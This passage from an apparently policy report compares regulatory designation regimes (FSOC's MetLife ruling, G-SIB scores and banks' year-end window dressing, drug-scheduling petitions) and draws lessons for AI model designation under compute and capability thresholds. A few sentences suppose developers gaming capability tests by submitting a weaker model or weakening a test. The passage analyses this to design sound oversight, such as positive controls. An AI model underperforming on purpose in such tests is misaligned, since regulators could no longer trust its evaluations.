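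Finally, the council refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The company put the cost in the billions of dollars and argued that it could weaken the firm the council wanted to make safer. Collyer relied on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency*, which struck down a rule on power plants because the agency had treated cost as irrelevant. This part of her opinion is more debatable, because the statute requires the council to consider "risk-related" factors, and the cost of compliance is risk-related only if it makes the company's distress more likely.

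The opinion finds that the council had not demonstrated MetLife's danger in the way it had promised to, but does not find that MetLife was harmless. Jack Lew, the Treasury secretary, objected that the ruling left a huge and highly connected company with less oversight than before the crisis, according to Lincoln Daily News' *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'*, and the government appealed. A new administration was in office by the time the appeals court dismissed the case on 23 January 2018, which later references to Collyer's opinion record as a joint request by the parties. No higher court ruled on whether the council must weigh costs.

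### How the other companies lost the label

GE Capital escaped its designation by shrinking. General Electric announced in April 2015 that it would sell most of the business, and the council lifted the designation in June 2016. By then GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half, given up its American banks and reduced its use of short-term borrowing. Regulators hope a burdensome designation will have this effect, because it makes the company less dangerous. But the designation was only part of the reason for the sale, since General Electric and many of its investors also wanted it to become mainly an industrial company again.

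AIG, which the government had rescued in 2008, had also sold large parts of its business, much of it before the council designated the company. The council released AIG in September 2017 and Prudential in October 2018, although Prudential's balance sheet had grown since 2013. Jeremy Kress, a law professor, criticized the Prudential decision in a 2018 article subtitled "The Unwise and Illegal Deregulation of Prudential Financial". Both insurers were released after a change of administration had changed the council's members, so waiting turned out to work about as well as suing and to cost much less than selling half the company.

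The council's guidance has shifted back and forth with the same political changes. In 2019 it decided to look first at risky activities across a market, and to designate a single company only as a fallback and after a cost-benefit analysis. Venable's *Tinker, Tailor, Banker, FSOC Designation* (2023) describes the reversal in November 2023, when the council dropped the cost-benefit analysis and gave designating companies the same priority as regulating activities. The total number of companies it had ever designated was still four. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reported that business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, then asked the Treasury secretary to repeal the new guidance.

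They largely got what they wanted. On 25 March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose a return to most of the 2019 approach, under which it would designate a company only if regulating the activity itself could not address the risk (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). Debevoise expects the path to designation to become longer and narrower (*Back to the Future*, 2026). The council says its proposal, *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (FSOC, 2026), would make the process more rigorous and transparent. It accepted comments until 14 May.

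Under the proposal, the council could tell a company which steps would deal with the risk, and the company could avoid designation by taking them. KPMG (2026) calls this an "off-ramp". It gives a company a reason, which MetLife lacked, to be candid about its weaknesses. But it works only if the company expects to be designated otherwise. MetLife's review took 17 months from notice to vote, and a company that expects the rules to change every few years may prefer to wait.

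### How the bank score works

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of central banks and supervisors that writes international standards, relies much more on arithmetic. Its label is "global systemically important bank", or G-SIB. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, explain the calculation as it stood during the years they studied. It used 12 indicators of a bank's activity, such as total exposures, claims on foreigners and payments. For each one, the Committee divided the bank's figure by the total for about 80 large banks, which gives roughly the bank's share of the world market in basis points, or hundredths of a per cent. The score is a weighted average of these shares. (A thirteenth indicator, trading volume, joined the list in 2021.)

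A bank with a score of 130 or more is a G-SIB. Its score determines its bucket, and the bucket sets its surcharge, the extra capital it must hold as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. Risk-weighting makes safer assets count for less.

| Score in basis points | Bucket | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 3 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 4 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 5 | 3.5% |

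Suppose a bank has a score of 234 and €600 billion of risk-weighted assets. Its surcharge is 1.5 per cent, or €9 billion of capital. If it reduced its score to 229, the surcharge would fall to €6 billion. Shareholders' money usually costs a bank more than borrowed money, and if the difference is eight percentage points a year, the lower surcharge would save the bank €240 million a year.

The bank has a 6 per cent share of the world's over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that two parties agree privately instead of on an exchange. This indicator has a weight of one-fifteenth, so a share of 600 basis points adds 40 points to the score. If the bank cuts its derivatives by an eighth, it loses the 5 points it needs to lose. (The world total shrinks slightly as well, which gives back a fraction of a point and still leaves the bank under 230.)

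A bank may be able to reduce its derivatives total without giving up any real business. Suppose it pays a fixed interest rate on €10 billion under one contract and receives the same rate on €9 billion under another. The contracts count as €19 billion of derivatives. In a practice called compression, the parties can replace them with one contract for €1 billion, which leaves the bank's exposure to interest rates unchanged.

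A bank with a score of 290 would gain nothing by losing 5 points, because it would stay in the same bucket. The threshold at 130 is a cliff where duties jump from none to many, so a small change in score matters greatly there. The boundaries between buckets are smaller cliffs. Because the score is a market share, a bank's score rises if it stays the same size while its rivals shrink at year-end, which gives it a reason to shrink too.

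The United States adds a second score that counts a bank's reliance on short-term funding, and the bank must meet the higher of the two surcharges (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2020, *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*). The American method uses fixed parameters instead of market shares. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026) complain in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, an industry group's analysis, that surcharges have therefore risen with economic growth, even where banks have not become more important. The Federal Reserve proposed a revision in March 2026. Fixed compute thresholds for AI models similarly cover more models as training compute grows, but a relative measure would bring back developers' incentive to look smaller than their rivals.

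Supervisors may use their judgement to place a bank in a different bucket from the one that matches its score, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. Garcia and colleagues describe this as a power for exceptional cases. The 2025 G-SIB list had the same 29 banks as the year before. Bank of America and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up to the third bucket and Deutsche Bank moved down to the first, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment* (2025).

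### Shrinking for New Year's Eve

Ten of the 12 indicators in the older formula, with 87 per cent of the weight, came from the bank's balance sheet on the last day of its financial year. This encourages window dressing, which means improving a figure for the measurement date and letting it return afterwards. The official score is calculated only for that day, so to detect a dip, researchers have to reconstruct the score for the other quarters from figures that banks report to their supervisors.

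*Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2018), a European Central Bank study, examines year-end changes in the systemic-importance scores of 97 euro-area banks between 2014 and 2017. Eight were global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), and another 14 had to report their indicators. In the last quarter of the year, scores fell by an average of 2.3 points across all banks, by a further 3.2 at the reporting banks and by a further 11.6 at the G-SIBs. Banks that did a lot of business in repos, which are very short loans against securities, cut their scores by about 7 points more than others. A bank can reduce its repos within days by not renewing them.

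Garcia and colleagues extended the method to 166 banks in the European Union and to early 2020. They found that the average G-SIB lowered its score by nearly 20 points at the end of the year, and that some lowered theirs by more than 70. They then compared each bank's official score with their estimates for the quarters on either side. Without the year-end drop, up to 13 banks would have faced higher requirements in at least one year, three because they would have joined the G-SIB list and ten because they would have been in a higher bucket. The lower scores saved these banks more than €31 billion of capital. Several banks dropped into a lower bucket at every year-end and returned to the higher one in the next quarter.

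These are estimates, because Garcia and colleagues couldn't see the quarterly figures of banks outside the EU, whose size affects every bank's share of the world total. When they assumed that the banks in that total had also shrunk sharply at year-end, 11 banks still crossed a threshold. A stricter comparison, which used estimated scores for the fourth quarter as well, reduced the number to between five and nine. The count is less certain than the pattern, but even five misplaced banks would be a lot on a list of about 30.

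A dip in December doesn't prove that banks are trying to lower their scores, because customers do less business over the holidays, and bank taxes and contributions to rescue funds also depend on year-end figures in some countries. Better evidence comes from comparing banks that had more to gain from a lower score with banks that had less. Behn and colleagues found larger falls at reporting banks whose previous score was within 20 or 30 points of a bucket boundary. Garcia and colleagues looked at G-SIBs that already faced a national surcharge at least as high as the global one, so a lower global score would save them nothing. Those banks behaved no differently from other reporting banks.

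American banks seem to rely mainly on cutting derivatives at year-end. Berry and colleagues compared eight G-SIBs with 20 other large banks and found that the G-SIBs' derivatives fell by 13.4 per cent relative to the others' in the fourth quarter, about the size of the cut in the invented example. None of the other 12 indicators they tested showed a statistically significant fall. To check whether the dip predated the surcharge, they used bank filings on interest-rate derivatives, which go back to 1996. After the surcharge began in 2016, the G-SIBs' swaps fell by a further 10.4 per cent and forwards by 24.3 per cent at year-end relative to other banks'. The banks evidently chose the item that was cheapest to cut, since compression lets them reduce derivatives at very little cost.

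*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) is the most complete study, covering 70 of the largest banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022. It compares banks close to a bucket boundary with banks further away, before and after the rules took effect. The two groups behaved similarly at first, but then the banks near a boundary began to cut their derivatives more. Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the year-end fall in derivatives to the G-SIB rules. That half is €30 trillion of contracts at face value, or about 5 per cent of the world total. Their results for repos are less certain.

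The European banks' federation disputes this, objecting that the paper treats all year-end changes as window dressing and does not measure seasonal causes (EBF 2026). Some earlier studies can be criticized for this, but the objection is hard to apply to a paper that attributes only half the fall to the rules and estimates that half by comparing banks with one another in the same December. The German central bank's *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, by Kamil Pliszka and Carina Schlam, also finds that G-SIBs cut their year-end exposures about twice as much as other banks, especially near a boundary, and reverse the cuts early the next year.

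Migueis and Peirce (2025) examined whether the surcharge had made banks less risky and found only "limited evidence" that banks manage their activities to avoid a higher one. They measured growth in each activity, not December dips. Their finding is consistent with those dips if surcharges change banks' year-end figures more than their underlying activities. However, Behn and colleagues also found a long decline in G-SIBs' scores apart from the yearly dips, which they attribute partly to the rules.

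### Averaging over the year

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024), a consultation published with the Naylor paper, proposed replacing year-end values with an average over the year, preferably of daily values. In the invented example, a bank that cut its derivatives by an eighth for two weeks would then lower its score by about 0.2 points instead of 5. To lower it by the full 5 points, the bank would have to hold fewer derivatives all year.

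There is some earlier evidence that reporting averages reduces window dressing. Garcia and colleagues cite research on American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, in which a move toward quarterly averages undid much of the window dressing of capital ratios. In the data that Berry and colleagues used, banks already reported short-term wholesale funding as a daily average, and it showed no significant year-end fall. Most of the indicators reported without averaging also showed no significant fall, which weakens this second piece of evidence.

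Banks object to averaging mainly because of the work it requires. GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three financial industry associations, told the Committee that daily or even monthly averages would be a serious operational burden and suggested using the quarter-end figures that banks can already produce. Window dressing is harder for four dates than for one, but banks know all four in advance. One study that Naylor and colleagues cite found that EU banks' repo volumes fall by about 12.5 per cent just before an ordinary quarter-end and by 25 per cent at the end of the year. The Committee acknowledged that some assets are hard to value every day. It also warned that if it used daily averages for only some indicators, banks might shift their window dressing to the rest.

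The reform has stalled, or at least slowed. The Basel Committee called window dressing "unacceptable" when it announced its 2024 consultation. It proposed a trial year in 2026, with banks reporting both kinds of figure, and a full start on 1 January 2027. The Committee discussed the replies in November 2024 and carried the work into 2025 (Basel Committee, 2024). In March 2026 the central bank governors and supervisors who oversee the Committee endorsed a targeted review of the G-SIB standard (Basel Committee, *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III*, 2026). In May the Committee "took stock" of its work on window dressing and agreed to consult on a separate question about cross-border exposures within Europe. It lists the 2024 consultation as closed and shows no final standard with it.

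### Whether the label also pays

A bank that the authorities have designated too important to fail might be able to borrow more cheaply, because lenders expect the government to rescue it. If so, the designation would bring a benefit as well as the surcharge.

*The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking* (Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt, 2015) looked for such a benefit in share prices. It used an event study, which compares a share's movement around a piece of news with the movement predicted from the wider market. The new G-SIB regulation reduced the value of the banks it covered, but officially naming those banks partly offset the loss. In the label-value model, B was positive but smaller than C. Event studies of this sort are hard to interpret, since investors could guess most of the names before the authorities published them, and plenty of other news affected bank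 shares in those years.

The borrowing advantage of large American banks appears to have shrunk after the 2008 financial crisis. Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, in *The End of Market Discipline?*, found that American bond investors between 1990 and 2012 charged most financial firms more for taking more risk, but not the largest firms, which suggests that investors expected those firms to be rescued. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office reported on 42 statistical models comparing the borrowing costs of large and smaller banks. All 42 showed large banks borrowing more cheaply in 2008 and 2009, but more than half showed them paying more from 2011 to 2013. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, found that investors considered a rescue of the biggest American banks much less likely after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

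This evidence doesn't show that the label itself lowers funding costs. Lenders expect a rescue because a bank is large and closely tied to others, and they knew which banks those were before any list existed. A bank with 128 points is presumably about as likely to get help as one with 132. A bank therefore has reason to be important but stay off the list, since it keeps any implied guarantee and avoids the surcharge. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the year-end dip kept three banks off the list, which put them in this position. The insurers didn't act as if the label benefited them either. Lincoln Daily News reported that MetLife had said it was considering breaking up its business to shed the label.

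### From balance sheets to capabilities

An AI developer can be in a similar position to the bank with 128 points. Customers can discover how good a model is by using it, so a strong model may earn much of its reputation without an official label, while its developer avoids the duties of designation. Designation adds prestige only to the extent that buyers learn something from it that they couldn't find out for themselves, which is more likely when few customers can test for the dangerous capability.

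The MetLife case would matter to any American agency that designates models by judgement. If the agency publishes criteria, a developer can hold it to them in court. Vague criteria are safer for the agency but give developers little idea of whether they ought to come forward. An agency that asserts a model "could" cause great harm, without estimating how, would repeat the council's mistake. A developer would also find it harder than GE Capital did to get out of designation, because it can't show that a dangerous ability is gone as easily as a company can show that it has sold its loans.

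AI rules also have sharp thresholds, but whether window dressing is possible depends on the trigger. Annual revenue is a total for the whole year, and training compute only accumulates, so a developer can't drop below either threshold for a day and then return. The closest match to a bank's year-end reporting date is a capability test on a known date. A developer could submit a weaker version of its model for testing, then add better tools or more training.

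Finance offers much less evidence about firms exaggerating their risks to gain designation than about firms avoiding it. Banks and insurers wanted to look smaller or safer to these regulators, and there is little sign that any sought designation for the prestige, a motive AI developers sometimes have.

The largest difference between banks and AI developers is in their records. Banks' balance sheets are audited, but an audit would not have stopped the window dressing, because the banks really did not hold the contracts on 31 December. Researchers detected it because supervisors also collected figures for September and March, under the same definitions, from banks with and without a reason to shrink. Nobody audits a model's capabilities in this way, and the developer usually runs the tests itself. If a model does badly at hacking in the official test, there is no comparable earlier result to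 show that it did better before.

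## Drug scheduling petitions

A new medicine, like a new AI model, has no earlier record for a regulator to check, and its maker runs many of the tests that determine how strictly the law will control it. American regulators have worked under these conditions since 1970, when Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act. The act sorts drugs that people might abuse into five schedules, which are a kind of designation. Most companies that petition the government want their own products removed from the schedules or moved to a less restrictive one, but some have also pressed for tighter control of competitors' products.

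### The schedules and who decides

| Schedule | Legal test, simplified | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | High potential for abuse, no accepted medical use, no accepted safety even under a doctor's care | Heroin, LSD |
| II | High potential for abuse, accepted medical use, risk of severe dependence | Oxycodone, fentanyl |
| III | Less potential for abuse than I or II, accepted medical use, moderate risk of dependence | Ketamine, anabolic steroids |
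| IV | Low potential for abuse compared with III | Diazepam (Valium) |
| V | Low potential for abuse compared with IV | Cough medicines with a little codeine |

Before scheduling a drug, officials must consider eight factors. Three concern its potential for abuse, the history and current pattern of that abuse, and the abuse's scope, duration and significance. Two concern the scientific evidence of what the drug does in the body and the general state of knowledge about it. The other three are the risk to public health, the risk of dependence, and whether the substance is an "immediate precursor", one chemical step away from a drug already controlled. The statute does not weight the factors or define "abuse".

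Scheduling factors that concern past abuse provide little evidence about a drug that has never been sold. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) searched police laboratory records and online drug forums for samidorphan, a new compound not yet on sale in any country, and found no trace of abuse. It would have found none even if the drug were very dangerous, so the decision rested on laboratory and clinical studies. *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2020), the DEA's proposal to remove the drug from scheduling, describes these studies at length.

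Section 811 of title 21 of the US Code, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, allows the attorney general, the health secretary, or "any interested party" who files a petition to start a change to a drug's scheduling. A petitioner may ask the government to add a drug to the schedules, move it between them, or remove it. The attorney general has delegated the decision to the DEA, a law enforcement agency, but the DEA must first send the file to the Department of Health and Human Services. There the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes a scientific evaluation, and the National Institute on Drug Abuse reviews it.

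The health department's findings on scientific and medical matters bind the DEA. If the department recommends leaving a drug uncontrolled, the DEA may not control it. In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department and the DEA had agreed in all 84 cases that reached a final decision (Hasse, 2026, *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*). This suggests that the department has real authority, though the count leaves out stalled cases, where one would expect to find disagreements.

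### Petitions to escape a label

Naloxegol and samidorphan both began in Schedule II because chemists can make them from opium alkaloids. Like training compute, this trigger is easy for officials to check but reveals little about danger. Both drugs block the receptors that opioids activate, so they prevent opioid effects instead of producing them. Their makers needed a rebuttal, an argument that a product should escape designation even though it meets the trigger. They had good precedents, since the DEA had descheduled naloxone, now used to treat overdoses, in 1974 and the related drug naltrexone in 1975.

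Fenfluramine had been in Schedule IV since 1973, and Zogenix wanted to sell it to treat seizures in children with Dravet syndrome, a severe form of epilepsy.

| | Naloxegol | Samidorphan | Fenfluramine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | AstraZeneca | Alkermes | Zogenix |
| Schedule before release | II | II | IV |
| Petition | 22 March 2012 | 14 April 2014 | 18 October 2018 |
| Health department's evaluation | 8 August 2014 | 19 December 2019 | April 2021 |
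| DEA's proposal | 29 October 2014 | 10 December 2020 | 19 July 2022 |
| Release | 23 January 2015 | 19 April 2021 | 23 December 2022 |
| Time from petition to release | 2 years 10 months | 7 years | 4 years 2 months |

AstraZeneca developed naloxegol for constipation caused by opioid painkillers. It is naloxone with a long chemical tail that keeps most of it out of the brain. The DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2014) cites tests on animals trained to give one response to morphine and another to no drug. After receiving naloxegol, the animals gave the morphine response less than 20 per cent of the time, which counts as not recognizing the drug as morphine. Naloxegol relieved no pain in rodents and caused no euphoria in clinical studies. Among patients on opioids, 2 per cent had withdrawal symptoms after taking it, compared with less than 1 per cent on placebo, as expected from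 a drug that blocks opioids.

Naloxegol was still in Schedule II when the FDA approved it for sale on 16 September 2014, and The Pink Sheet's *AstraZeneca's Movantik Clears FDA; Launch On Hold Pending DEA Action* reported that the company was holding back the launch until the DEA acted. The DEA's final rule, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2015), appeared 129 days after the approval. AstraZeneca had evidently expected this problem, since it filed its petition 18 months before it applied for permission to sell the drug.

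The samidorphan petition took much longer. The DEA spent a year gathering data before it sent the file to the health department, which then needed four years and eight months to write its evaluation. The final rule, the DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2021), followed 16 months later. A drug patent lasts long enough to make a seven-year wait tolerable, but an AI developer would have retired its model long before the ruling.

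Samidorphan and fenfluramine were both removed from the schedules despite other safety concerns. Alkermes combined samidorphan with olanzapine, an antipsychotic, to limit the weight gain that olanzapine causes. BioWorld's *Slammin Sami FDA panels endorse Alkermes drug but provide no home run* reported that opioid-related hazards were still a key topic when FDA advisers met to discuss the tablet. Fenfluramine had caused serious heart damage when people took it with another diet drug, phentermine. The DEA responded to the one public comment on its proposal by saying that these were "cardiac effects, not psychological effects". The schedules deal with abuse, and patients on fenfluramine must still have their hearts monitored under a separate FDA programme, according to the Federal Register's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2022). Similarly, an AI developer's proof that its model was useless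 for hacking would not show whether the model could help someone make biological weapons.

Fenfluramine's earlier history shows how much the system depends on someone wanting a change. The DEA first proposed descheduling the drug in May 1997, but that September its makers took it off the American market because of heart damage. The manufacturer later withdrew its petition, and the DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2003) ended the process for that reason. The drug's potential for abuse had not changed, but the company no longer had anything to gain from descheduling. Fenfluramine stayed scheduled until Zogenix found a new use for it and filed a new petition, 21 years after the original proposal.

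The release affected fairly few organizations. The DEA counted 27, which together held 40 registrations to handle fenfluramine. They would no longer have to pay registration fees or meet the DEA's requirements for physical security, records and reports. Most prescribers could also now give patients a prescription for a full year's supply instead of six months', according to Practical Neurology's *Fenfluramine No Longer Listed as Controlled Substance for Seizure Disorders* (2023).

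### Marijuana and the tax on Schedule I

Congress put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970. NORML, a group that campaigns to legalize it, filed the first petition to change this in 1972. In 1988 the DEA's own administrative law judge ruled in the petitioners' favour (NORML, *A Brief History of Cannabis Rescheduling Petitions in the United States*). The ruling was only a recommendation, and the head of the DEA rejected it in 1989.

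By then the schedule had tax consequences that its drafters had not planned. In 1981 a drug dealer persuaded the Tax Court to let him deduct his business expenses. Congress responded with section 280E of the tax code, which forbids such deductions for anyone "trafficking" in Schedule I or II substances. The section also applied to the marijuana shops that states later began to license.

Suppose a licensed shop takes in $10 million a year. It spends $6 million on the marijuana it sells and $2.8 million on rent, wages and other expenses, which leaves a profit of $1.2 million. An ordinary company would pay 21 per cent of that profit in tax, or $252,000. Section 280E lets the shop subtract the cost of its stock but not its other expenses, so it pays 21 per cent of $4 million, or $840,000, which is 70 per cent of its profit. MMJ Daily's *Trump administration moves state licensed MMJ to Schedule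 III* gives a similar rate, "70% or more", for the hardest-hit companies. A move to Schedule III would therefore save this shop $588,000 a year, even if nobody treated the drug as less dangerous.

The health department recommended moving marijuana to Schedule III in 2023, and the Justice Department proposed the change in May 2024. The law does not define "currently accepted medical use", and the health department had replaced the DEA's strict test for it with an easier one. On 18 December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to complete the rescheduling quickly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Consequences of Rescheduling Marijuana* (2025).

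In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved FDA-approved products containing marijuana, and marijuana sold under a state medical licence, to Schedule III. The acting attorney general skipped the usual hearing by using a power to reschedule drugs to meet treaty obligations. Saul Ewing's *DEA Reschedules FDA-Approved Marijuana Products and State-Licensed Medical Marijuana to Schedule III* explains that all other marijuana stayed in Schedule I, including marijuana that shops sell for recreational use. The same plant can now be in either schedule depending on the seller's licence, so a company that wants the less restrictive schedule has to change its licence but not its product.

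The order states that medical licence holders are no longer subject to section 280E. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Announces Controlled Substances Act Scheduling Changes*, it also encourages the Treasury to consider relief for past years, but expressly does not rule on what any particular company owes.

The less restrictive schedule has also brought new burdens. While all marijuana was in Schedule I, state-licensed sellers broke federal law but did not have to complete DEA paperwork. Now they face federal registration, with a DEA deadline that fell on 29 November 2026. Jackson (2026), in *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended*, argues that the rules now disrupting state medical markets make sense for a pharmaceutical drug, which marijuana isn't. For a very small seller, the compliance costs could exceed the tax saving.

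Recreational sellers are still waiting for a decision on moving the rest of marijuana to Schedule III, which was the subject of an 11-day hearing in the summer of 2026. The DEA admitted only outside parties understood to oppose the change, according to Law360's *DEA Picks Only Pot Foes To Join Rescheduling Hearings*. Its regulations reserve hearings for people whom a proposed rule would harm, which favours opponents when the rule would loosen restrictions. In September the Government Accountability Office reported gaps in the agencies' written policies for evaluating drugs, and the judge paused the case at the request of three opponents. Hasse notes that the report made no finding about marijuana.

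The judge later refused to reopen the hearing but allowed more briefs, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). On 6 November, Angell (2026) reported in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* that both sides had filed their final briefs and the judge had not yet decided. The judge's decision is a recommendation that the head of the DEA can reject, as happened after 1988, and the losing side can go to court. Nebraska, Indiana, and Louisiana have also challenged the April order in a federal appeals court with their *Petition for Review* (2026).

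### Labels for other people's products

In each of these cases, the companies cared about the label on their own products. A company may also benefit if the authority labels another company's products but not its own.

Kratom is a tree from Southeast Asia whose leaves people chew or brew as a stimulant and painkiller. The leaf contains mitragynine and a trace of a much stronger compound, 7-hydroxymitragynine. In August 2016 the DEA announced a plan to put both compounds in Schedule I temporarily, which would have banned the leaf. Sellers and customers protested, and the agency withdrew the plan in October.

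Other companies later began selling tablets of concentrated 7-OH, often in the same shops as the leaf. In July 2025 the FDA recommended controls on these products and said it was not targeting natural kratom leaf. Trade groups for leaf sellers, including the Global Kratom Coalition, supported the recommendation, while makers of 7-OH products opposed it. The leaf sellers had good commercial reasons to support it, because the tablets took customers from them and any deaths or addictions the tablets caused might have led the government to ban the leaf as well. They may also have been right, because 7-OH acts strongly on the same receptors as morphine.

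Purdue Pharma went further and argued, in a petition to the FDA about generic copies, that one of its own products had been unsafe. The petition did not seek to change the drug's schedule. Purdue had sold the opioid painkiller OxyContin since 1996. In August 2010 it replaced the original tablet with one that was harder to crush for snorting or injecting, and the patents on the new tablet lasted many more years.

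A generic manufacturer usually wins approval by showing that its product matches one the FDA has already approved. It can copy a discontinued drug unless the FDA finds that the original maker withdrew it for reasons of safety or effectiveness. In July 2012 Purdue asked the FDA to make that finding about the original OxyContin. The FDA did so on 16 April 2013, the day the original's patents were due to expire, and refused to approve generic versions of it. The FDA reasoned that Purdue's new tablet offered the same pain relief with less potential for abuse.

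The finding cost Purdue almost nothing in sales, because it had stopped selling the old tablet nearly three years earlier. In the label-value model, C was close to zero and B was the revenue that generic copies would have taken. An admission of danger could still matter in lawsuits, and Purdue faced many. The timing suggests a commercial motive but does not prove the safety claim false.

In May 2013 the FDA rejected the same claim from Endo Pharmaceuticals about the original version of Opana ER, another reformulated opioid, because people could still prepare the new version for injection. In 2017, after abuse had shifted from snorting to injecting, the agency asked Endo to take the new version off the market. Both companies stood to gain from a finding of danger, so the FDA could not use their motives to decide which one to believe. It had to examine how each tablet held up when someone tried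 to misuse it.

Even a correct comparison between two products can miss the wider effect of removing one. The economists William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power later argued that the reformulation of OxyContin had pushed many users to heroin. A similar problem could arise if an AI developer that keeps its models on its own computers called for controls on equally capable open-weight models. The developer might be right about the danger, but it would also be asking the government to remove its cheapest competitors. An authority would need evidence about what people do with downloaded models and what they would use instead.

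### Asking experienced users what they like

The most direct evidence of whether people will abuse a new drug comes from a human abuse-potential study. The maker pays for the study and usually hires a specialist firm to run it. The maker therefore has many ways to produce a reassuring result, such as recruiting people who barely notice the effects of drugs, giving them a small dose, or asking the wrong question.

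FDA guidance published in 2017 rules out most of these options. Volunteers must have taken similar drugs for pleasure but not be dependent on them. Before the main study, each one receives a placebo and a known drug of abuse without knowing which is which, and only those who clearly prefer the drug continue. In the main study, every volunteer takes every treatment in random order, and neither the volunteers nor the staff know which one is being given. Doses of the new drug must go well above the medical dose, because people who abuse a drug are likely to take more than the prescribed amount.

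The volunteers then mark how much they like the drug "at this moment" on a line from 0 to 100, where 50 means neither like nor dislike. The known drug of abuse serves as a positive control, a treatment that should produce an effect if the test works. Under the guidance, its average peak score should exceed the placebo's by at least 15 points. If it doesn't, the study has failed, and a low score for the new drug is not evidence that it is safe.

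One of the samidorphan studies compared three doses of the drug with a placebo and two doses of the opioid oxycodone in 41 recreational opioid users. Oxycodone scored 73.3 at 15 milligrams and 81 at 30, while samidorphan scored about the same as the placebo, at 50 to 51. The smaller dose of oxycodone scored 22 points higher than the placebo, so the volunteers could evidently recognize a drug they liked. One person reported euphoria after the highest dose of samidorphan, compared with 11 after the higher dose of oxycodone.

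These figures come from the DEA's 2020 proposal, which gives the single report of euphoria as 2.1 per cent. That implies about 48 volunteers instead of 41. Presumably some dropped out, and the liking scores cover only those who finished. Leaving them out could not have improved the result much. Even if all seven had rated samidorphan at 80, the average would have risen only to about 55.

A second study, in 42 users, added naltrexone, a similar drug that had been free of controls since 1975. Euphoria occurred in 15 per cent of people after the higher dose of samidorphan, 8.8 per cent after the placebo, 8.6 per cent after naltrexone and 53.6 per cent after oxycodone. The difference between samidorphan and the placebo comes to four people, and the liking scores did not differ significantly.

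Naltrexone mattered even more in the animal studies. In one experiment, rats that had learned to press a lever for morphine gave themselves samidorphan more often than an inactive solution, which looks like a sign of abuse potential. The health department suggested that the researchers had kept reminding the rats of morphine between doses. A further experiment removed this flaw and added naltrexone. The rats still took more samidorphan than salt water at the highest dose, but they took about as much naltrexone, and far more heroin than either. The health department's conclusion that samidorphan had no statistically significant reinforcing effect is generous. The data support the narrower claim that rats found it no more attractive than naltrexone, which nobody thinks needs control.

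A company has more reason to look for a flaw in a study and run it again when the result is unwelcome than when it is welcome. In this case the flaw was plausible and the repeat had a better design. The FDA could also see both experiments, so the company could not present the second one alone.

### From drug studies to AI tests

An AI tester can borrow the positive control fairly directly. Before testing a new model for hacking ability, the tester could test an older model known to have that ability, using the same prompts, tools and number of attempts. If the older model fails, the test is too weak and a low score for the new model is uninformative. The control should be only slightly above the threshold for designation, because a test that detects exceptional hacking ability can still miss ordinary competence. The two doses of oxycodone served a similar purpose by showing that the scale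 could register different degrees of liking.

The comparison is imperfect because a drug, once taken, acts without further effort from the tester. A new model may need different prompts or tools from the older one before testers can see its capabilities, so a method that works on the older model, the positive control, can still fail on the new one. Testers can use the positive control to detect a test that is too weak in general, but not one that a developer has weakened for a single model.

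Two other parts of the drug system could help with that. First, the FDA encourages companies to submit study designs for review before starting, which makes it harder to choose a favourable method after seeing the results. Second, although companies produce most of the evidence, the FDA's scientists rate it and their department's conclusions bind the DEA, whereas most AI developers rate their own evidence.

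The hardest part of reproducing this process for AI models would be completing it quickly enough. Samidorphan's evaluation took almost five years, but Executive Order 14409 allows the government at most 30 days. An outside body could meet that deadline only if it agreed on the protocol and chose the control model before the developer finished training.

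## The European Union's systemic-risk label for AI models

The EU's AI Act applies its systemic-risk label to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these capabilities before training, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. This presumption is the main trigger for the label, and because developers can estimate compute before they train a model, the process can start earlier than a drug evaluation. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office.

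### Notice before training

Under the current law, as given in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model gets the label if its capabilities meet the definition or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission must adjust the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the text of July 2026 still has the original figure.

EU legislators amended the Act that month through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the changes line by line. The Omnibus postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI to 2027 and 2028 (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The official text shows no change to the two articles that govern the systemic-risk label.

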